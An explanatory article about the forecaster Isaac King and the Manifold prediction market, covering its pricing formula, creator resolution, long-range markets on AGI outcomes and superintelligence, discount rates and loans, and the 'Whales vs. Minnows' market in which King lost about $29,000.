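# Isaac King on prediction markets and forecasting AI

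## Who Isaac King is and how Manifold works

Isaac King is a programmer, blogger and forecaster who trades and writes questions on Manifold, a prediction market website where people bet play money on future events. Traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as an estimate of how likely the event is. Users ask about elections, sport, their private lives and, often, artificial intelligence. King has written markets on how advanced AI will turn out. In 2023 he lost about $29,000, before a partial refund, on a market named "Whales vs. Minnows". He has also argued that people worried about AI should stop using "p(doom)", an informal term for someone's probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

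King's public work appears on Manifold, where his account is IsaacKing; on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk; and on his blog, Outside the Asylum. The blog developed around Magic: The Gathering, a card game whose high-level tournaments he has judged for more than ten years. In *Isaac's Blog Writing*, a funding application on Manifund, a site where people post projects for others to fund, he counted over 60 articles in four years. Some already dealt with probability, such as an explainer on Bayesian reasoning about shuffled decks. He was an early Manifold user, and in 2022 he compiled its community FAQ, which earned him one of the site's first bounties. On Manifund, he describes himself as "Proud holder of first place on the inverse Manifold profit leaderboard."

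### Manifold since 2021

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021. A grant from the blog Astral Codex Ten helped start it, and the FTX Future Fund ($1.5 million) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (over $340,000) later gave larger sums. The currency is mana (Ṁ). Manifold's *Community FAQ* (2022), which King compiled, listed the price as 100 mana to the dollar and gave gambling law as the reason for using play money. Users could buy mana but could not cash it out; they could only have Manifold donate its value to charity.

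Manifold has offered real-money betting once, from September 2024 to March 28, 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Manifold (prediction market)*. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) reported that the site's growth and revenue had been unimpressive and that it was turning to a "sweepstakes" model, a legal way around most American gambling bans. Mana, the site's play money, remained the default throughout, and selected questions got a second version in "sweepcash" on the same page.

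Manifold's chief executive, Stephen Grugett, explained the retreat in a March 2025 letter to investors. US regulators had loosened their limits on election and sports markets, which favoured established exchanges such as Kalshi. Fewer people than expected had used sweepstakes, and the second currency confused users. The company, by then three people, planned to seek income from recruiting and tournaments sponsored by firms, and it aimed to become the leading platform for AI forecasting. Manifold is still running but uses only mana, and new accounts start with Ṁ1,000.

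### How a bet moves the price

A market begins when a user writes a question, describes what will count as YES, sets a closing date and pays a creation fee. Trading on a yes-or-no question opens at 50%. Each YES share pays one mana if the market resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO; a NO share does the reverse. A YES share and a NO share together are therefore always worth one mana, so Manifold can issue one of each for every mana it receives.

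Traders can post limit orders, which are standing offers to bet at a chosen price, and Manifold fills a new bet against those first. Whatever remains goes to an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price, so nobody has to wait for a partner. The formula works on a pool of shares that the creation fee pays for. If the pool holds y YES shares and n NO shares, then, in the notation of Manifold's *API* (2022), every trade must keep

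y^p × n^(1−p) = k

where k is fixed until someone adds more mana to the pool. The exponent p let creators in 2022 choose an opening probability other than 50%. For a market that opens at 50% with equal numbers of shares, p is one half, and the rule reduces to keeping y × n constant. The YES price is then n / (n + y).

If a creator pays Ṁ100, the pool starts with 100 YES and 100 NO shares. Their product is 10,000 and the price is 50%. If traders then spend Ṁ100 on NO, the pool holds 200 YES and 50 NO shares. The product is still 10,000, but the price falls to 50/250, or 20%.

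Now someone bets Ṁ10 on YES:

1. The Ṁ10 becomes 10 YES and 10 NO shares, and both go into the pool, which holds 210 YES and 60 NO.
2. The trader takes out YES shares until the product is back at 10,000. With 60 NO shares in the pool, 166.7 YES shares have to stay.
3. The trader leaves with 43.3 YES shares, and the price is now 60/226.7, about 26.5%.

If the market resolves YES, those shares pay Ṁ43.3, a profit of Ṁ33.3. If it resolves NO, the trader loses the Ṁ10. The same stake would have bought 50 shares at a constant price of 20%, but the purchase itself raised the price, so the trader paid about 23% on average. Someone who thinks the true chance is 30% can expect to gain by buying until the price reaches 30%, which here takes about Ṁ15.5, and to lose on any shares bought after that. In a pool ten times as large, the Ṁ10 bet would have moved the price only to 20.6%. Small bets move prices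 more in thin markets, so a price with little mana behind it deserves less trust.

*Designing Prediction Markets* derives the constant product from the requirement that the price always equal n / (n + y). Suppose a trader spends a tiny amount dm on YES. The pool's NO shares rise by dm. Its YES shares rise by dm and fall by the number the trader receives, which is dm divided by the price, or dm × (n + y)/n. The net change in y is −dm × y/n. So y shrinks by the same proportion that n grows, which keeps their product constant.

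These figures ignore fees. In 2022 Manifold charged a fee of 10% × (1 − the probability after the bet) × the amount bet, or about Ṁ0.7 on the bet above, and gave all of it to the person who wrote the question.

### The creator decides

The person who creates a market also resolves it, as YES, NO, or a percentage if the truth lies in between, and may use personal judgment. The founders knew this was odd, and they conceded in their launch post that a creator could be dishonest or that traders could simply disagree with the decision. But the arrangement allowed questions that no ordinary exchange would list, such as the post's own example, "Will my date with [X] go well?"

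King wrote in his FAQ that, under Manifold's early rules, "Nothing" happened when a creator resolved a market wrongly or never resolved it. He advised traders to avoid markets whose creators they distrusted. To judge a creator, they could read the creator's past resolutions and the comments under them, or ask on the site's Discord server. Creators could bet in their own markets. Trading on inside information was welcome, but King warned that a trader and creator who colluded would both lose their reputation.

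A price on Manifold estimates the chance that the market's creator will resolve it YES, so traders have to assess each creator as well as the event. An exchange that settles every question itself has one rulebook and one reputation, which traders need to assess only once. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and traders think there is a 5% chance that the creator will resolve YES even if it doesn't happen. A fair price is then 10% + (90% × 5%), or 14.5%, and nearly a third of that comes from the risk of a wrong resolution. Vague wording also distorts the price, even when the creator is honest, because traders have to guess how the creator will read the question. The effect is tiny for a market on next week's football result, but it could account for most of the price in a market on whether AI has gone well for humanity.

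An AI market from May 2023 shows the problem. A new user, Quinesweeper, asked whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders quickly pushed the price down from 50% to 10%. Then Quinesweeper began buying YES. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Quinesweeper had inside knowledge or was planning a fraud, and some feared that a stranger with no record would resolve the market falsely. Manifold's staff promised to correct any wrong resolution, so that people could bet only on whether a statement would appear. Quinesweeper knew that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, was about to publish a statement signed by the heads of the leading AI companies. It came out on May 30.

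Manifold still lets creators resolve their own markets, but it has since limited that power. Moderators overturn resolutions in exceptional cases, and only moderators or staff can now cancel a market and return everyone's mana, which creators could also do in 2022.

### King's projects for Manifold

In late 2023 Manifold offered $30,000 in prizes for community work. People posted proposals on Manifund, investors could buy a share of any future prize, and judges then put a dollar value on what each project had achieved. King listed four projects: a search and trading dashboard, blog writing, tournaments, and an FAQ on e/acc ("effective accelerationism", an online movement in favour of faster AI development).

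The dashboard did best. King argued in Manifund's *Improve my third party searching and betting tool* that Manifold had to keep its site simple for casual visitors, so heavy users lacked tools that they could build themselves. He already had a working search engine and wanted to add many more features, including automatic bet sizing by the Kelly criterion, a formula for what share of a bankroll to bet given the bettor's edge. Eventually, a trader would only need to enter a probability, and the software would handle everything else.

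He reported doing less than that. He fixed bugs and made many small improvements, but at one point he had to switch off the script that fetched new markets because it was slowing down his blog. People most praised a tool he added for adding or removing topic labels on many markets at once, which Manifold's moderators used to sort the site. He did not report finishing the automatic bet sizing. The judges' median valuation still rose from $500 in December to $1,000 in the final round, though only two judges gave figures in that round. One judge thought the project had mattered mainly because it pushed Manifold to improve its own search page.

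King had already run two tournaments, a Magic event with 16 players and a programming contest with about 30. The programming contest was based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 3 points and the other got none. Entrants wrote programs of at most 240 characters, and a program could read its opponent's code and even run it. The contest was run as a Manifold market, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, in which each program was an answer that traders could bet on.

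Of 62 submissions, 42 remained after disqualifications. The winner, by a user called Multicore, simulated what its opponent would do now and what it would do after being betrayed twice. If the opponent would cooperate now but retaliate after the betrayals, the program played tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move. Otherwise it defected. It scored 85 points, the only score above the 84 that each program would have earned if all had cooperated. The program that always cooperated came last.

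Under King's rules, he would tell the winner privately and briefly reopen the market, so that the winner could buy shares in a known result as a prize. Multicore made roughly Ṁ2,500 that way. Another entrant, roma, had missed the clause and asked whether it had been in the rules; King replied that it had been there since the beginning. Roma had also worked out that the easiest way to profit was to pick a strong program, enter others that would help it win, and bet on it. Traders could pay to change the outcome they were betting on, a weakness that Whales vs. Minnows exposed on a far larger scale.

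King then tried to make tournaments a regular feature, but few people joined. By his last update in Manifund's *Manifold Tournaments*, the sequel had one entry and a planned league for the video game Among Us had five signups. "Seems there just isn't that much demand for tournaments," he wrote. The judges' median valuation was zero in both rounds. King also proposed the e/acc FAQ and debated with Chen whether it could be fair, but he doesn't say in his Manifund comments that he finished it.

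### Where he writes about markets

King has written little about market design on LessWrong. The 20 posts listed there under King's name, dated May 2022 to October 2024, cover subjects such as the prisoner's dilemma, rocket physics, units of measurement and the ethics of lawyers. The most popular is about whether Christopher Hitchens changed his mind about waterboarding, and a later one is about why people choose weak passwords. A few concern AI, including "Stop talking about p(doom)", but none of the titles indicates that the post gives his own forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) will arrive.

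King writes about markets on his blog and in comments under other people's Manifund projects. He announced four pieces for the blog project: "Prediction markets are not polls", a calculator for the return on long-term bets, "Understanding Subjective Probabilities", and a post on subsidies. Chen valued the first at $400, more than the next two together, and later noticed people citing it in more and more places. Chen's one complaint was that King had left out an advantage of markets over polls, which is that bettors can show how strongly they believe something by how much they stake. A poll counts each answer once, while a Ṁ100 bet moves a price much further than a Ṁ1 bet, though this is an advantage only if the people with the most mana to spend also know the most.

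None of the four was among the articles King said he was working on when he applied. Those articles included a retrospective on Whales vs. Minnows and an investigation into how informative a market like "will AI wipe out humanity" can be, given its distorted incentives. He had announced neither by January 2024, when his updates on the project stopped. The main evidence of his views on the second subject is the AI markets he wrote and his comments on other people's attempts to fix long-range markets.

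## Markets on surviving AGI, and why distant questions are hard to price

One of King's markets is about what the reason will be if humanity survives artificial general intelligence (AGI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, created a better-known version on Manifold, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*. He describes it as a duplicate of King's market with different options. It closes in 2200.

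Both markets assume a good ending, and traders bet on its cause. The prices of the answers add up to about 100% however unlikely a good ending is, so they don't show the chance of survival. Someone who gives humanity a 1% chance can still bet on how that would happen.

King's condition is survival, but Yudkowsky counts an outcome as "okay" only if existing humans don't die or suffer some other awful fate and it achieves at least 20% of the value that a fully successful transition to superintelligence could have. His standard for full success is coherent extrapolated volition, his earlier proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. An AI that took the stars but let people live undisturbed on Earth would meet King's condition and almost certainly fail Yudkowsky's.

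The choice of condition also changes the prices. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an indifferent AI leaves humans a reserve to live in, a 10% chance that engineers give AI the right goals, and a 60% chance that everyone dies. In a market conditional on survival, the reserve should trade at 75% and good engineering at 25%. The reserve doesn't meet Yudkowsky's bar, so in a market conditional on that bar, good engineering should trade at 100%. A price from one market therefore can't be used as a forecast for the other, even if their answers are worded identically.

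Some traders thought meeting the bar was harder than solving the technical problem. One called the bar "ridiculously, insanely high". Another argued that a few of the vast number of possible futures hold most of the value, so capturing 20% of that value would take far more luck than surviving.

Yudkowsky's answers are mostly specific scenarios about alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The table shows Manifold prices for ten of them at two points, after 559 and 593 people had traded.

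| Reason for an okay outcome | 559 traders | 593 traders |
|---|---|---|
| A simple method works, such as training on human data and rewarding kindness | 17% | 19% |
| AI advances gradually enough for safe trial and error | 8% | 18% |
| Something wonderful that no listed answer describes | 8% | 16% |
| Ordinary alignment work is easier than Yudkowsky expects | 15% | 9% |
| AI systems do the alignment research | 13% | 9% |
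| A new kind of AI, easier to align, overtakes deep learning | 9% | 6% |
| Long delay and enormous effort solve alignment first | 5% | 6% |
| Early AI makes civilisation saner and better at coordinating | 5% | 5% |
| A worldwide halt lasts until people can enhance human minds | 7% | 3% |
| Competing AGIs, with humanity among them, hold each other in check | 1.3% | 1.5% |

The price of the answer about gradual progress more than doubled between the two, although total trading differed by only about Ṁ10,000 out of roughly Ṁ370,000. The small prices are even less reliable. One answer, a joke about people who think a long list of happy endings makes a happy ending more likely, stood at 3% when the answer about a balance between competing AGIs stood at 1.3%.

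Yudkowsky explains the joke's serious point in the description. People tend to give an outcome more total probability when someone splits it into many parts and leaves the alternative whole. He warned that he could write 15 stories about things going well without making any of them more likely. The answers also overlap. Better coordination could lead to a worldwide halt or to a successful alignment effort, and whoever resolves the market would have to pick the "reason". Yudkowsky runs another version in which traders submit their own answers, which solves the problem of missing stories, but the answers can still overlap.

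### One superintelligence or several

King built another Manifold market, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, from a list of predictions by the researcher Jacy Anthis. Traders bet on whether the first superintelligence will have no equal for long enough to become more powerful than any single government. The market closes in 2300. In April 2025 the price was 64%, with 18 traders and a volume of only Ṁ321.

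Anthis reduced the question to the order of three events: the creation of the first superintelligence, its becoming more powerful than every individual government, and the creation of the second superintelligence. The market resolves YES if the second superintelligence comes last, and NO if several superintelligences exist before any has that much power. King requires less power than the usual idea of a singleton, an agent stronger than any rival, because an AI could be stronger than each government separately and still lose to an alliance of them.

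King would make the final judgement but take Anthis's clarifications into account. He wanted Anthis to feel comfortable betting at the odds in the original prediction, which would only make sense if the market matched what Anthis had meant.

That rule soon mattered, when a trader called firstuserhere argued that superintelligences need not be general. One system might far exceed humans in a hundred fields and another in a different, overlapping hundred, so several could exist before any became a singleton. Anthis replied that a superintelligence has to be an AGI first, because if one field were enough, the definition would need exceptions to exclude existing systems. Firstuserhere doubted that anyone could tell how far a system's abilities extend, and cited AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, which played a brilliant move in one game and a run of terrible ones in another.

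Anthis's reading is more workable, because if specialised systems counted, chess programs would have settled the question before the market opened. Excluding those systems as rivals also favours YES, and Anthis held YES shares. King had invited that arrangement. But the 64% now depends on one person's understanding of "superintelligence", and someone else will have to apply it if the question is still open in a century.

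### AI at the card table

King's Manifold market on Magic: The Gathering, *Will AI reach human-level performance in Magic*, had a near deadline and a test he could run himself. It would resolve YES if, before 2026, an AI could win at least four games out of ten against King or a similar player. Both sides would use the same deck and have the same amount of time, at least 30 minutes a game. The AI could know the deck's contents in advance, but its designers could not build it for that deck. King said he regularly reached the top eight of qualifying tournaments but never won one.

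The price on Manifold was 21% in January 2025, with 38 traders. It was 11% by September and 5% in December, weeks before the closing date of January 2, 2026. King suspected that existing methods would be enough if someone trained an AI on Magic through self-play, meaning games against itself, so he did not think the falling price reflected a limit of the technology. He pointed out that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, was already six years old. Another trader guessed that the job would cost less than $100,000. Traders were therefore partly forecasting whether anyone would bother to do it, and they could think highly of AI and still expect the answer to be no.

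General-purpose chatbots had not closed the gap by themselves. In the 2026 discussion *I taught LLMs to play Magic*, a former competitive player reviewed several games between language models and found the play too weak for the results to be very meaningful. But the developer had mostly run cheaper models, so the games are little evidence of what the strongest ones could do.

King was interested in AI's abilities well before that, and in June 2022 published a short LessWrong post about OpenAI's image generator, titled "Can DALL-E understand simple geometry?" DALL-E 2, the version at the time, often mixed up which object belonged where. The blogger Scott Alexander bet $100 that image models would get past this. The models had to draw five odd scenes, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, and he would win if, for at least three of the five,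 one picture in ten was right in every detail. Alexander announced his victory in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. By 2026 even cheap models could handle far busier pictures. When the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked Google's Nano Banana 2 Lite for a crowded puzzle scene with a hidden raccoon, it drew a woodland festival full of animals, market stalls and banners, although one banner read "FOREST FIVAL".

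### What a bet has to earn

Traders who bet on a question that closes in 2300 have to leave their mana in it when they could be using it elsewhere, a problem the Magic market didn't have. Someone from Manifold conceded in a June 2022 comment on Astral Codex Ten that long-range markets can be inaccurate because locking up money for ten years isn't worth it.

In late 2023, Evan Daniel, an engineer with 20 years' experience of prediction markets, asked for funding to improve prices near 0% and 100%. In Manifund's *Extreme probabilities project*, he wrote that it is hard to express more than about 95% confidence in a market. King liked the goal and offered $750 if the project fully succeeded, but he expected it to fail because it did nothing about discount rates. A trader's discount rate is the return available elsewhere, which a new bet has to beat.

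King put the average growth of mana at about 4% a month. If a market stands at 3%, a NO share costs Ṁ0.97 and pays Ṁ1, so a trader who is certain of NO earns 3.1% in total. At 4% a month, the same mana would grow that much in about 24 days. If the market resolves later than that, the bet is a bad one, even though it is sure to win. In the singleton market, a trader certain of YES at 64% would gain 56%, but mana growing at 4% a month would gain that much in just over 11 months, and the market runs for centuries.

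King's calculator for long-term bets converts a bet into an equivalent monthly interest rate, using the formula (payout ÷ cost)^(1/months) − 1. A NO bet that is certain to win, in a market at 3% that resolves in a year, earns about 0.25% a month.

Most traders aren't certain, and for them the effect is larger. A trader who puts the chance of an event at q, with T months to go and a monthly discount rate of r, should buy YES only below q/(1+r)^T and NO only above 1 − (1−q)/(1+r)^T. Between those prices, the trader should do nothing. If q is 50%, r is 4% and the market resolves in a year, that range runs from 31% to 69%. Over 275 years it covers practically every price, so the singleton market may be at 64% only because the last trade left it there.

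The 4% figure is open to question because it describes growth across the whole site, while the right rate for a trader depends on the other bets available to them. King ran a market on whether the mana supply per account (including balances, mana invested in markets, liquidity and bounties) would fall in any calendar month before the end of 2025. The market stood at 95% on Manifold with five traders, and King thought YES almost certain. If mana per account can shrink, a typical trader cannot count on 4% every month. A lower rate narrows the range of prices that nobody corrects, but no plausible rate makes a bet lasting until 2300 attractive.

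### Subsidies, bundles and loans

In the Manifund discussion, King explained why subsidizing a market by adding mana to its pool doesn't solve this problem. Prices move less in a larger pool, so traders can bet more, which makes the time they spend on research and on placing the bet more worthwhile. But the return on each mana stays the same. With a big enough subsidy, a trader could put Ṁ10,000 instead of Ṁ100 on NO in a market at 3%, and would still earn at most 3.1%.

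Daniel planned to bundle several unlikely events and let people bet on how many would happen, while trading bots kept the bundle in line with the individual markets. King dismissed such devices as "further epicycles", but the arithmetic partly supports Daniel. If ten unrelated events each trade at 3%, the matching price for "none of them happens" is about 74%. Someone certain that none will happen earns 36% on that bet. Betting against just one of the events earns 3.1%, which is worth waiting almost eight months for. The forecaster Nuño Sempere also thought bundling useful in its own right, and suggested that Manifold could deal with discounting by matching traders' returns.

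King's objection still applies to the individual markets. To bring those prices down, a bot has to buy NO in all ten markets and tie up Ṁ0.97 for every Ṁ0.03 it could earn. The bundle could end up priced sensibly while each of the ten markets stayed overpriced.

Daniel didn't expect to fix prices beyond 99%, and would have been happy with a clear improvement between 95% and 98.5%. After building the calculator, King wrote, "I think I stand corrected on the whole." Traders had neglected many markets that offered more than 4% a month, so lack of attention was part of the problem, and subsidies and bots can help with that. He said subsidies and bots might work for some markets priced at 1–10% and resolving within one month to five years.

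The longer end of that range makes sense only for people buying YES. Buying NO at 10%, even when NO is certain, beats earning 4% a month only if the market resolves in less than three months. But someone who buys YES at 1% and believes the true chance is 10% expects to multiply the stake by ten, which beats 4% a month even if the market takes nearly five years to resolve. Traders therefore have much more reason to correct a long shot priced too low than one priced too high, so distant, improbable events tend to look likelier on Manifold than traders think they are.

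Daniel's project never got far enough to test any of this. In January 2024 all eight judges, including King, valued it at zero. King called the problem extremely important but saw no progress on it.

King wanted to change the structure of the market itself. He mentioned larger loans and "some sort of log payout market structure" by Robin Hanson, an economist who pioneered prediction markets, but didn't describe how Hanson's version would work. Loans return part of a trader's stake while the bet is still open, so the trader can use it elsewhere. King warned that they carried a "massive bankruptcy risk".

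*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* uses the example of a Ṁ100 bet on a fair coin that pays off after a week. A trader who discounts by 1% a day values the bet at −Ṁ6.8 without a loan. If Manifold lends back 1% of the remaining stake each day, the value is −Ṁ6.6. If the trader instead receives, and keeps, interest of 1% a day on the stake, the value is −Ṁ0.07. The paper therefore recommends interest, perhaps at higher rates for small accounts. Interest would create new mana, and the resulting inflation would raise the return that other bets have to match.

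Manifold dropped loans in spring 2024 and later brought them back on more generous terms. Under its April 2026 rules, every user can claim free loans worth 1–3% of their positions a day, up to the amount they invested. Paying members can also borrow at 0.03% a day, or roughly 0.9% a month. A bet has to beat only that rate if the member can still borrow and has no better use for the mana. A sure NO at 3% is worth buying up to 103 days before the market resolves, instead of 24, and a sure YES at 64% is worth buying up to five years before, instead of 11 months.

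The bankruptcy risk that King feared remains. Balances can go negative when a borrower's bets fail, so Manifold caps total loans and limits borrowing on any one market to 5% of a trader's equity. Traders can also use the low loan rate as a benchmark for deciding which distant questions to abandon. In January 2026 a trader posted a tool on Manifold (2026) that lists positions earning less than the 10.9% a year that a loan costs, and recommended selling those before borrowing. One user found almost Ṁ4,000 of bets that weren't worth keeping.

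AI extinction markets may not qualify for loans. Only "ranked" markets, which count towards Manifold's leagues, are eligible, and they need more than ten traders. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* lets moderators unrank any question that can never resolve, and gives "Will all humans die by AI" as its example. The guidance also allowed Manifold to withhold its own subsidies from such questions, but the site ended those subsidies for all markets in 2024, according to Manifold's *Bring back the "Subsidized" toggle* (2025). Private donors can still add mana, but a post on Manifold warns that much of what they add to a multiple-choice market after its creation is lost.

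### Can anyone collect on extinction?

If AI kills everyone, the people who bet on extinction can't collect their winnings. A YES share in an extinction market is therefore worth something only if its owner can sell it beforehand to a trader who thinks extinction is more likely, while a NO share pays out in every future where its owner is alive to spend the mana.

Because of this, the price doesn't reflect the risk. Suppose a market asks whether AI will cause human extinction within a year, and traders can borrow at 10.9%. Those who care only about profit will buy NO until the price falls to about 10%, then stop because the return no longer covers the loan. They should do this whether they think the risk is zero or 50%. Real traders also have other motives. One person in Yudkowsky's market said he bet mainly to convey information to people with influence over research, and he refused to sell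 when another trader told him to put the mana into something that would resolve sooner. His bets may well be sincere, but they don't give the price the meaning that profit-seeking normally would.

Forecasting sites without stakes avoid the lock-up problem, but forecasters who care about points still have a strong incentive to give low probabilities of near-extinction, because high answers would be rewarded only after almost everyone was dead. On Metaculus, where people submit probabilities for points and stake no mana, 76 forecasters gave a 2% probability to *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024).

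King's survival question avoids this problem by excluding futures in which nobody can collect. Yudkowsky's does too, except for one answer in which civilisation collapses and a wiser one replaces it, which he counts as okay even if many people now alive die. But winners would collect only play money in a world that AI had transformed, which may not motivate them much. The singleton market doesn't exclude futures in which nobody can collect, so anyone who expects an all-powerful AI to be lethal has reason to avoid YES, however likely they think such an AI is.

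King also tried to measure the risk itself with Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, which depends on a poll he plans to hold in 2100 among philosophers, AI professionals, top forecasters and, if there are any, superintelligences. He'll ask what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. If King is dead, whoever is in charge should run the poll as he would have. The price was 38%, with 17 traders. That is a guess at the experts' answer, so a trader who believes the danger was grave in 2023 can still get paid if humanity survives.

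One commenter objected that hindsight would distort the answers, since experts would be around to give them only if things had turned out fine. Another replied that historians discuss the danger of the Cuban missile crisis without enormous bias. The comparison only partly supports King, because historians have records of how close the two sides came to war, and nobody knows whether AI's near misses will leave any. The wait is a bigger obstacle, because someone who in 2025 expected the experts to say 5% could buy NO for Ṁ0.62 and receive Ṁ0.95 in 2100, a return of about 0.6% a year.

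## A market decided by its own traders: Whales vs. Minnows

In April 2023 King created a Manifold market whose outcome depended only on the bets themselves, unlike his AI markets, where betting can't change how AI turns out. The market would resolve YES if, when it closed, traders held at least 10,000 times as many YES shares as there were people holding NO. King called it "Whales vs. Minnows", after the site's slang for traders with very large balances and traders with small ones, because it counted shares on the YES side but people on the NO side. A rich trader could buy a million YES shares and all of them would count, but on the NO side the same trader would count as one holder, just like a newcomer who had bet a few mana.

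Manifold users call this kind of market whalebait, meaning that its outcome depends on how much traders spend and not on any outside event. Accrue's *Manifold Markets*, a list of the site's busiest questions, shows 1,366 traders and a volume of about Ṁ6.3 million for Whales vs. Minnows, compared with Ṁ7.3 million for a market about whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. Two markets on their own trading volume had even higher volumes, but only 51 and 77 traders.

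The main account of what happened is a guest post by the blogger Resident Contrarian. Manifold, the company that sold King his mana, commissioned it for its newsletter.

### Who controls the closing time

Traders soon objected that King could choose when the market closed. The closing time matters little on most questions, because a football result is the same whether trading stops on Sunday or Monday. But this market's result depended on the share count when trading stopped. Suppose the YES side is 300,000 shares short. A whale who knows that trading stops in one minute can buy the missing shares and leave the other side no time to respond. Someone on the NO side who knows the closing time can have 30 friends wait until the last minute to bet, raising the target by 300,000 shares when it is too late for anyone to buy them. A creator who could bet and set the deadline would have had an enormous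 advantage.

As a remedy, a council of three users took over resolving the market, and a future bitcoin hash would set its closing time. Jacob Cohen, who co-hosted a podcast about Manifold, later listed his service on the council in a funding application.

A hash is a long number computed from data. The bitcoin network adds a new block of transactions about every ten minutes, and each block's hash is public, but nobody can predict it. If people agree beforehand on a rule that turns the hash of some future block into a closing time, they get a random time that everyone can check and King can't influence. A bitcoin miner could in principle throw away a block whose hash they disliked and hope for a better one. In 2023 that meant giving up a reward of 6.25 bitcoin, worth more than $150,000, which was far more than anyone could win from the market.

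This dealt with the objection about King, but it didn't make the contest even.

### Ten thousand shares per minnow

With 500 people holding NO, the YES side needed 5 million shares. Each additional NO holder raised that by 10,000. A YES share never costs more than Ṁ1, so the whales had to pay up to Ṁ10,000, or about $100, to cancel out one minnow. One recruiting tool brought in new users for $2 each. At those prices, someone could spend $1,000 on 500 recruits and force the other side to spend up to $50,000.

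The whales could pay slightly less than Ṁ1 a share, but much less only if someone was betting heavily against them. Each mana put into the market creates only one YES share, so 5 million shares require at least Ṁ5 million. Suppose 500 minnows have bet Ṁ50 each and the pool started with Ṁ1,000. That makes Ṁ26,000, and the YES side has to supply the other Ṁ4,974,000. It would gain at most Ṁ26,000, or $260, if it won, and lose almost $50,000 if it didn't. The bet makes sense only for someone at least 99.5% sure of winning.

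A rich trader who bet on NO made betting on YES more attractive. If one person put Ṁ2 million on NO, the target rose by only 10,000 shares, while the whales could win up to Ṁ2 million more. Wealthy traders therefore had a reason to bet against each other, and small traders could decide which wealthy traders won.

The price also worked against the whales. At 50%, a small bet of Ṁ10 on NO buys about 20 shares. At 95% it buys about 200, so a minnow who joined when the whales seemed to be winning stood to collect ten times as much. Each big purchase of YES therefore made NO a better bet for the next newcomer, and each newcomer meant the whales needed another 10,000 YES shares. The whales could escape this cycle only if people stopped joining the NO side before the whales ran out of mana.

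### What King tried

King was betting on YES, and he tried to reduce the number of NO holders as well as increase the number of YES shares. He offered to buy out people with small NO positions. A minnow with 100 NO shares could win at most Ṁ100, about $1, by holding on, but if that minnow sold out, the YES side would save up to $100. Almost any price between those amounts would leave both better off.

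He also bought control of recruited accounts, which let him sell their NO shares so that the accounts no longer counted. Both tactics paid people to leave, which gave others a reason to join. A recruiter who had spent $2 on an account and sold it for $50 could use the money to recruit 25 more. Buyouts work best against a fixed group of opponents, but anyone with an email address could open a Manifold account.

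King bought much of the mana he used with dollars, though winning would only have earned him more play money. The market cost him about $29,000. At 100 mana to the dollar, that is Ṁ2.9 million, enough to cancel out 290 minnows at the full price. Recruiting that many minnows at $2 each would have cost $580.

Then King said that the money had run out, and the price of YES collapsed. YES shares would be worthless if the total fell even one short of the target, so their value depended on whether somebody would keep buying. Once the main buyer had stopped, the other YES holders could sell immediately or hope that a new whale would take over. The first to sell got the best price, and each sale reduced the number of YES shares that traders held, which put the target further out of reach and gave the rest more reason to sell. Depositors in a bank run face much the same choice. The last price in Accrue's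 listing is 8%.

Manifold later refunded $25,000 of the roughly $29,000, leaving King about $4,000 down. The winners seem to have kept their mana, since one was still known afterwards for keeping the gains. So Manifold returned most of the money it had received, while the mana it had sold stayed in circulation. That could be expensive, because users could still donate mana to charities at the time, with Manifold paying the dollars.

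The case for the refund is fairly strong. Manifold presented itself as a play-money site, and keeping $29,000 that one user had spent in a contest over a share count would have looked bad. But a refund can't protect the next person, who has to decide how much to spend without knowing whether the company will refund them too. If traders came to expect refunds, they would have less reason to stop spending.

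### Did the crowd beat the rich?

In a sense, a crowd of small traders beat concentrated wealth. King had far more mana to spend than a typical opponent, and he lost because a great many people each did something small. This couldn't happen in an ordinary prediction market, where a trader with Ṁ1 million can outbid a thousand people with Ṁ100 each.

I think the number in King's rule explains more of it than the crowd does.

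Some of the minnows were recruited with money. At $2 each, a recruit cost as much as 200 YES shares at the full price. If King had required 100 shares per NO holder, the whales could have offset each recruit for $1 and won by outspending the other side. He required 10,000, so the whales had to spend up to $50 on shares to offset each dollar spent on recruiting.

The crowd did not collect most of the winnings. A trader posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as "Manifold user" named Catnee and Marcus as the two biggest winners. The market accounted for half the profit of the site's top trader at the time, apparently Marcus. Manifold pays by the share, so a minnow who bet a few mana on NO won only a few more, no matter how much they had done to decide the result.

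### What critics had against whalebait

A prediction market is supposed to move mana from bad forecasters to good ones. People who are often right grow richer, their later bets move prices further, and prices become more accurate. Critics of whalebait argue that it disrupts this process, because traders can get rich by predicting only how much other rich traders will spend. The winners can then use that mana to move prices on elections or AI, where they may know nothing.

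The two winners are conflicting evidence on whether skill at whalebait goes with skill at forecasting. Catnee made the most and then, according to a Manifold user, lost it all on bad predictions. Marcus was still the third-best trader on the site after Manifold stopped counting whalebait profits, and had given away more mana than the market had brought in. The commenter thought the two skills go together to some extent, but wouldn't claim that good whalebait hunters are good forecasters in general, and two people are too few to settle the question. Catnee's losses do suggest that the damage to prices can correct itself, since a bad forecaster with a fortune tends to lose it, though prices may be worse in the meantime.

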